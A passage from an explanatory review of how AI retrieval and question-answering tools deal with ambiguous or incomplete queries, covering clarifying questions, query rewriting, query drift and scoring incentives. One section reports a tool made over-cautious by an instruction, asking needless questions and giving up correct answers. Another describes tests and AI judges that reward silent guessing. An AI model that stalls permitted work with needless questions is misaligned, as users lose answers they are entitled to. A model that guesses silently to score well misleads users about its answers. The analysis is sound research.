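The penalties apply to questions that don't help distinguish the possible meanings and to questions asked after the meaning is clear. Even models that identified the user's meaning about equally often could differ substantially in efficiency.

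Yadav and colleagues measured what happens when a tool becomes too cautious. Before answering, a small model had to state what the question asked for and what each figure measured. With vaguely labelled records, its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none and its questions to the user rose from 1 to 33. With clearly labelled records, it still asked in 21 of 53 cases, though no question was necessary.

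The team calculated that this instruction is the best choice only if a needless question is between about half as bad as a wrong answer and equally bad. If a needless question is less bad than that, the tool should always ask, and if it is worse than a wrong answer, the tool should answer as before. For a leave entitlement, a needless question is surely much less than half as bad as a wrong answer, so always asking would be better than this instruction, and giving both figures would be better still.

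The team also proposes an order for choosing a reply. The tool should first use what it already knows about the user. If that isn't enough, it should state the basis of its answer and give the alternatives that would change the result. It should ask only if it has no basis for an answer, and decline if the data can't provide one. In the handbook example, the tool would answer 17 for an employee whose contract it knows and give both figures to anyone else.

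### Can the user supply what is missing?

Users who don't know which details matter may be able to supply them when asked. For example, an employee who has never read the handbook can answer "Do you work full-time or part-time?"

A clarifying question has to ask for something the user knows. The approved reply to the tenant asks for a location and a date, which most tenants can give. Asking which court or tribunal has jurisdiction would be less useful, because someone who knew that might not need the tool.

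Most tests replace the user with a program. *Clarify-Then-Search* (Wu, 2026) used 518 queries based on real searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. A simulated user had a full version of each query, answered up to three questions from it, and replied "unknown" if it didn't contain the answer. GPT-5.2 scored highest when models could ask one question, and ERNIE-4.5-Turbo-128K when they could ask three. Ta and colleagues' simulated users can also be uncertain, contradict themselves or change the subject. These designs are more realistic than a simulated user who knows everything, but they can't show how often real people could answer or would give up.

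Sometimes the tool can look up the missing detail. In one of Yadav and colleagues' tests, the amount an investor would receive depended on a fact in their records, such as whether they lived in India. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash retrieved that fact without prompting and answered correctly in all 20 runs. In one set of 15 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved the investor's residence every time, but in 14 of them it still repeated a figure calculated for a resident. An employer could similarly connect its handbook tool to staff records, but this would help only if the tool used the contract type it found there.

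### Tests that reward guessing

Models rarely ask what the user meant, even though asking is often sensible. One possible reason, which Sadi and colleagues cite from Kalai and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), is that tests which count only correct answers encourage models to guess. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 20% chance of being correct earns 0.2 points on average, while a question earns none.

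A penalty for wrong answers changes when a model should guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, a guess with probability g of being right is worth g − 4(1 − g) points on average, which is positive only when g is above 80%. The model could also be allowed to ask the user what was meant and answer after the user replies.

AI judges can have the same effect. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol assess answers that silently chose one reading of a vague question. It passed 42 of 52, even when it had a description of what each data field meant. A developer who used such a judge to train or select models would be rewarding silent guesses.

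Su and Cardie make a related argument that training teaches models to produce whatever human raters find helpful. Neither they nor Sadi and colleagues varied the rewards, so their experiments don't show that rewards caused the guessing. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* offers more direct evidence that training matters. When the original model and a trained version both asked exactly one question, the trained version scored 7.1% higher, so it had learned to ask better questions or use the replies better.

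Simply telling a model to ask may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every query or to ask vague questions. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

reward = ln(probability with the reply) − ln(probability without it)

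If asking whether an employee is part-time raises the probability of the answer "17 days" from 0.2 to 0.95, the question gets a reward of about 1.56. A vague "Could you clarify?" that leaves the probability at 0.2 gets no reward. A separate reward depends on whether the query was ambiguous, to teach the model when to ask.

### OpenAI's guidelines on asking

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the published Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The 2024 version included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. His *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the 2025 wording as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The newer version therefore allows a model to state its assumption instead of asking a question. Developers and users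 can override this guideline.

The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) also discusses asking as a way to avoid harmful actions. For example, an assistant asked to clean up a user's desktop might delete all the files. The assistant should therefore consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

"Appropriate" doesn't specify how likely or serious a mistake has to be before the model should ask. A model could follow the 2025 default by replying "Assuming you work full-time, you get 28 days", but the part-time employee would have to ask again to learn that they get 17.

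## Rewriting the query before it is answered

Many tools change a query themselves before they search or answer, rather than asking the user what they meant, which would require the user to send another message. A change to a query, by a user or a tool, is called a query reformulation. Users often reword a query after a poor answer. A tool may add search terms, or turn a follow-up such as "How many do they get?" into a question that makes sense without the rest of the conversation.

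All three can restore a missing scope term, but they can also invent one or drop one. In the first two rows of the table, a part-time employee asks, "How many days of paid leave do staff get in 2026?" In the last row, the question is "How many days of paid leave do they get?", and it follows a question about part-time staff in 2026.

| Reformulation | Restores a term | Invents a term | Loses a term |
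|---|---|---|---|
| The user rewords | Adds "part-time" | Copies "full-time" from the first answer, unsure which contract they have | Adds "part-time" but forgets "in 2026" |
| The tool adds search terms | Adds "part-time" | Adds "full-time" | Adds so much text that "2026" hardly affects the ranking |
| The tool completes a follow-up | "They" becomes "part-time staff in 2026" | "They" becomes "part-time staff in 2025", from an older question | "They" becomes "staff" |

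A tool can restore a term reliably only if it has some source for it other than the query.

### When the conversation contains the missing word

Follow-up questions are the easiest to rewrite because the user has often already typed the missing word. *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a shared test of how RAG tools handle conversations, includes the instructions for its rewriting model. The model must use earlier turns to fill in pronouns and references, invent nothing, and return a question unchanged if it is already clear.

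These rules are sensible, but they would miss some omissions. The model receives only the last three questions and answers, so it can't restore "part-time" if the employee mentioned it five questions ago. It would also probably leave "How many days of paid leave do staff get in 2026?" unchanged, because the question looks complete.

Another entry, *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), joined the user's last message to a rewrite by GPT-5.2 and searched with both. This consistently worked better than using either alone. Keeping the user's words also gives some protection if the rewrite drops one of them.

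Finding the right passages doesn't guarantee a good answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared full questions with questions whose details arrived over several turns. When the searches used the conversation history, the passages found across all turns reached a recall of 55.8, close to the 56.7 for the full question. The model still had to combine evidence from different turns, and its answers were less reliable across runs.

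*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models stuck to a wrong first reading and could do worse when users revised what they wanted. An employee who has received the full-time figure may therefore get a better answer by typing the full query in a new chat than by adding "I meant part-time" to the old one.

### Rewriting a question with background text

Retrieved passages may also supply details missing from a question. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) rewrote questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini scored 13.9% on the original questions and 37.2% on the rewritten ones.

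Majurski and Matuszek used only the chemistry and biology questions from the exam that the research organisation FutureHouse had manually validated and linked to published evidence. The exam as a whole came with explanations of the answers but too little background material. A language model removed the answers from the background text, and another used the remaining text to rewrite each question. A third step discarded rewrites that differed too much from the original or gave away more of the answer. The model being tested then received only the rewritten question.

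Across all the question collections, rewriting the question raised accuracy by an average of 13.0 percentage points. Accuracy was 13.5 points higher with rewriting than with the background text placed before the original question, which implies that adding the text alone did not help on average. The gain disappeared when a model had to rewrite the question and answer it in one step.

Majurski and Matuszek suggest that rewriting works because the model works out what the question means before answering it. They found that rewritten questions were closer in meaning to the background text, as measured by embeddings, and that this usually coincided with higher accuracy.

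A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that the rewriting model also received the correct answer. The description of the method and the printed instructions both show this, although Majurski and Matuszek call the comparison with background text fair because both sides had the same information. They told the model not to reveal the answer and screened for rewrites that did, but a model given the answer can still infer which reading the question writer intended.

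One of their examples shows how this could happen. The original question is what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals, and the rewritten question is which part of the electromagnetic spectrum those lasers operate in. The background text mentions the lasers but not the spectrum. That detail most likely came from the answer, which would also explain why the gain disappeared when the answering model had to do the rewriting itself.

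Rewriting also did not consistently beat the original question plus background text on the Humanity's Last Exam questions. Its advantage came mostly from older collections of factual questions. Majurski and Matuszek say that models may have seen the older questions in training, or that harder questions may require the full text.

The increase from 13.9% to 37.2% therefore shows how much a well-targeted rewrite can help, as did the experiment by Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, whose rewriting models also had the answers. The increase doesn't show that a tool could produce such a rewrite without already knowing the answer.

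Background text can still help show which missing details matter, even if it doesn't supply them. Suppose a search for "staff leave" returns a passage saying that leave depends on the type of contract. The employee's contract type is still unknown, but the tool could get an answer that covers both types by rewriting the question as "How many days of paid leave do full-time and part-time staff each get in 2026?"

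### Adding search terms

When a tool has no conversation or background text to draw on, a language model can add terms to the query from what it learned in training. Some methods add keywords. Others have the model write an imaginary passage that answers the query, then search for real passages that resemble it.

Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, tested ten such methods under the same conditions. They used three retrievers: BM25, the embedding retriever BGE, and SPLADE, which matches words but also adds related terms itself, using a trained model. The table gives average scores for five kinds of query on eight collections, calculated from their results with GPT-4.1 as the rewriting model. The measure, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results, and is shown here on a scale from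 0 to 100.

| Query | BM25 | SPLADE | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.9 | 55.9 | 59.9 |
| With added keywords (GenQR) | 49.3 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| With one imaginary passage (Query2Doc) | 54.7 | 53.6 | 62.2 |
| With five imaginary passages (MUGI) | 54.6 | 52.8 | 62.4 |
| With text guided by the collection (CSQE) | 53.5 | 54.0 | 61.6 |

Reformulation helped BM25 a lot, probably because the added text supplied synonyms. It helped BGE only slightly, and every method lowered SPLADE's average score. A developer who reads that a method improves search by ten points can't assume the same gain with a different retriever.

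The table leaves out a ninth collection, DL-HARD, because one of its figures looks wrong. With the original queries, BGE found only 23.1% of the relevant passages in its first 1,000 results, while BM25 found 68.1%. After every kind of reformulation, BGE found 83% to 87%. Including DL-HARD would make reformulation look much more useful for BGE than it is on the other eight collections.

These averages are also weak evidence about omissions, because they cover ordinary search queries, many of which needed no extra scope term. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) studied two harder situations in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*. They used older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, so the size of the effects may be different with newer ones.

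On a collection of web searches, adding an imaginary passage to the query raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 4.0 points when Llama knew the answer, but lowered it by 1.1 points when Llama didn't. Wrong names in the passage seemed to contribute to the drop, because retrievers give names a lot of weight.

A model's training data won't normally include a private handbook, so this should be common in workplace tools. Suppose the model writes "Full-time staff receive 25 days of annual leave" as its imaginary passage. That figure is right for 2025 but wrong for 2026, so a word-matching search could rank the old edition higher. Including "full-time" would also raise the ranking of the passage that a part-time employee doesn't need.

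The other situation was an ambiguous query, which Abe and colleagues tested with questions about names that several people, places or things share. For names with four or more meanings, Contriever, an embedding retriever, found 72.8% of the relevant documents in its first 100 results. Adding an imaginary passage lowered this recall by 25.5 points. For names with two or three meanings, it lowered recall by 17.0 points from 88.7%. BM25's recall hardly changed in either group.

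The added text mostly favoured popular meanings. For names with at least four meanings, it generally helped or did not harm searches for the most popular one, but it worked less well for the rarer ones. A method that reworded the question without adding an answer was less affected, at least with BM25. Models' default assumptions show the same preference for common cases, but here the preference takes effect before the model receives any documents.

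### Query drift

Even a single rewrite can depart from what the user meant, and the risk grows when a tool combines many. In *When More Reformulations Hurt*, Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand (2026) had a language model write between 3 and 50 reformulations of each query. The first few helped the search find more relevant passages, but the results then declined, and with 50 they were worse than with the original query alone.

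On another year's queries, even five reformulations made a standard search worse. The 50 passages it returned included 24.2% of all the relevant passages with the original query, and 22.4% with the reformulated version.

Their remedy, ReformIR, learns which reformulations to trust for each query. It searches with all of them and puts the results in one pool. Then it predicts the relevance of each passage d:

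predicted relevance = w₁ × BM25(Q₁, d) + … + wₘ × BM25(Qₘ, d) + w₀ × BM25(Q, d) + v × F(d)

Q is the original query, Q₁ to Qₘ are the reformulations, and F(d) measures how many words the passage shares with passages already found to be relevant. The weights start at random values. ReformIR takes a small batch of passages with the highest predicted scores and gives them to a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that scores each passage against the original query. ReformIR then adjusts the weights to fit the reranker's scores and picks the next batch, repeating this until the reranker has scored 50 or 100 passages.

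ReformIR quickly reduces the influence of a reformulation that brings in irrelevant passages. For a query about the ingredients of a medical injection, one reformulation was about what the ingredients were for. ReformIR gave it a low weight, and recall, the share of relevant passages found, rose from 26% to 36%. On the queries where five reformulations had lowered recall to 22.4%, ReformIR raised it to 29.9%.

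Scoring against the original query keeps the search close to what the user typed, which isn't always what they meant. If the original query is "staff leave", nothing in it would make the reranker score the part-time passage above the full-time one. The reranker might keep both, which would be enough for a good answer, but it can't supply what the user left out.

Drift can also come from splitting a query into parts. *ProSearch* (Liang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested searches for laboratory methods that had to meet three to five conditions at once, such as a particular cell type and temperature. Five of the seven ways of reformulating the query lowered the average nDCG@10. Splitting the query lowered the score most, from 0.290 to 0.232, because the search found passages that met some of the conditions but not all of them.

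The best reformulation raised the score only to 0.317. Reranking the first 100 results for the original query raised it to 0.474. When a query already includes its scope terms, checking passages against them seems to be a better use of computing time than rewriting the query.

### What a safe rewrite has to preserve

Liang and colleagues counted a written query as faithful to a list of conditions if it neither added nor omitted a condition. They also required the query to be clear and useful for a search. A language model checked the queries against these requirements, and experts who reviewed 120 of the accepted queries found all of them faithful.

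That check worked because the team had the list. A tool that rewrites an employee's query can check that "paid" and "2026" are still there, but it has no list showing that "part-time" should be there too. If it applied the rule strictly to the typed words, it could never restore a missing word.

*WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rewrite can add the wrong words. The system it describes rewrites searches for short videos on the Chinese app WeChat, using the person's recent searches and viewing. The paper calls an addition a hallucination if neither the query nor this context supports it. It calls an addition intent drift if the context supports it but it isn't what the person wants now. For example, one rewrite steered a search for "crepe cake" towards recipes, although the person wanted videos of people eating it.

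Based on these rules, it is reasonable to call a rewrite safe if it keeps every limit the user typed and adds another only when the context supports it and it fits the present question. Otherwise the tool should leave the query alone. The table applies this test to "How many days of paid leave do staff get in 2026?"

| What the tool knows about the user | Change to the query | Result |
|---|---|---|
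| Nothing | Adds "full-time" | Unsupported addition |
| They asked about full-time hours yesterday, for a colleague | Adds "full-time" | Intent drift |
| Their staff record says "part-time" | Adds "part-time" | Safe if they are asking about themselves |
| Their staff record says "part-time" | Adds "part-time", drops "in 2026" | Lost limit |

A tool can check the typed words and look for support in the context, but it is much harder to check whether an addition fits what the user wants now. Ren and colleagues compared 14 combinations of model and method, and in all of them rewrites drifted from the user's intent about two to five times as often as they made unsupported additions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rates of both faults, with unsupported additions in 0.8% of the queries that needed rewriting and intent drift in 4.2%. Checking additions against the context would therefore miss most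 of these faults.

The systems also often rewrote queries that needed no change. The version of WeFair now used in WeChat left only 53% of these queries as they were, and most of the other systems left fewer.

Adding only some of the missing words can also make results worse. One person searched for "education account", wanting the account of a particular city's education office, which they had visited before. WeFair added "bureau" and "video" but not the city, the one word that identified the account. The previous system had shown videos from the right account in the top two places, but after the rewrite that account was missing from the top six.

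These results come from video searches, where a poor result wastes a few seconds. A wrong answer about a contract can do more harm, so a tool for documents should probably rewrite queries less often.

### Why a rewriter can only guess

A rewriter has the same problem as the citation checker described earlier. If a full-time and a part-time employee type the same query and the tool has the same context for both, adding the same contract type to both queries will be wrong for one of them. A better language model doesn't fix this, because the tool needs context that differs between the two employees, such as a staff record or a reply to a clarifying question.

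A tool that always adds "full-time" to the query is right more often than one that varies its guesses to match the mix of staff. With the 80% share of full-time staff used earlier, always adding "full-time" is right 80% of the time. Adding "full-time" to a random 80% of queries and "part-time" to the rest is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

A wrong guess is also more harmful before the search than after it. In the earlier toy embedding, the vague query matched both leave passages equally well. Adding "full-time" lowers the part-time passage's similarity from 0.89 to 0.60, which could put it below the cutoff.

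A checker that compared the answer "28 days" with the rewritten query would approve it, because the rewritten query specifies full-time staff and 28 is correct for them. If the rewrite is hidden, the user can't tell that the tool chose between two figures, whereas an answer giving both would show that the question left out a detail.

Rewriting is much safer when it widens the search. A tool could keep the original query and run two more searches, one for full-time leave and one for part-time leave. The model then receives both figures, and the tool doesn't have to choose which one the employee meant. The tool does have to identify contract type as relevant, which it can sometimes do from the results of a first search. This also works only when there are few alternatives, since a long list would bring back the problem of drift.

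### Showing the rewrite to the user

A tool can also show its rewritten query, as some deep research agents show a plan before they start. If the employee saw "Searching for: paid leave, full-time staff, 2026", they could catch the mistake before reading the answer.

*I Could've Asked That* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for questions that a document can't answer. In the paper's example, a user asks why the judge Antonin Scalia decided to retire, but the article mentions only another judge's retirement. The tool explains the problem, offers a related question that the article does answer, and lets the user choose it or write their own. Someone who asked about unpaid leave, which the handbook doesn't grant, might get an offer to look up paid leave instead.

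The models of the time were poor at this. GPT-4 produced a question that was both answerable and relevant in 26% of cases, and Llama 2 7B did so in 12%. In 62% of the failures, the model had only rephrased or repeated the question. The scoring was also lenient about lost details. A rewrite counted as relevant if its names and other entities overlapped with those in the original by more than 50%, so a rewrite that kept two of three could pass even if the missing one was essential.

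Live tests of hidden rewriting give some idea of what users gain, but not of whether they would notice a bad rewrite. In a ten-day trial on WeChat, WeFair raised the click rate on results by 3.0% and lowered the rate at which people reworded their searches by 2.4%, compared with the previous system. That system also rewrote queries, so the trial doesn't compare rewriting with leaving queries alone. Fewer rewordings are also an uncertain sign of success, since users may not notice a wrong answer.

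To find out whether showing users the rewritten question helps, researchers could show it to a randomly chosen half of them and count how many correct it when it wrongly says "full-time". They would also need to include rewrites that still say only "staff", because these contain no wrong word and a part-time employee could read one carefully and still approve it.
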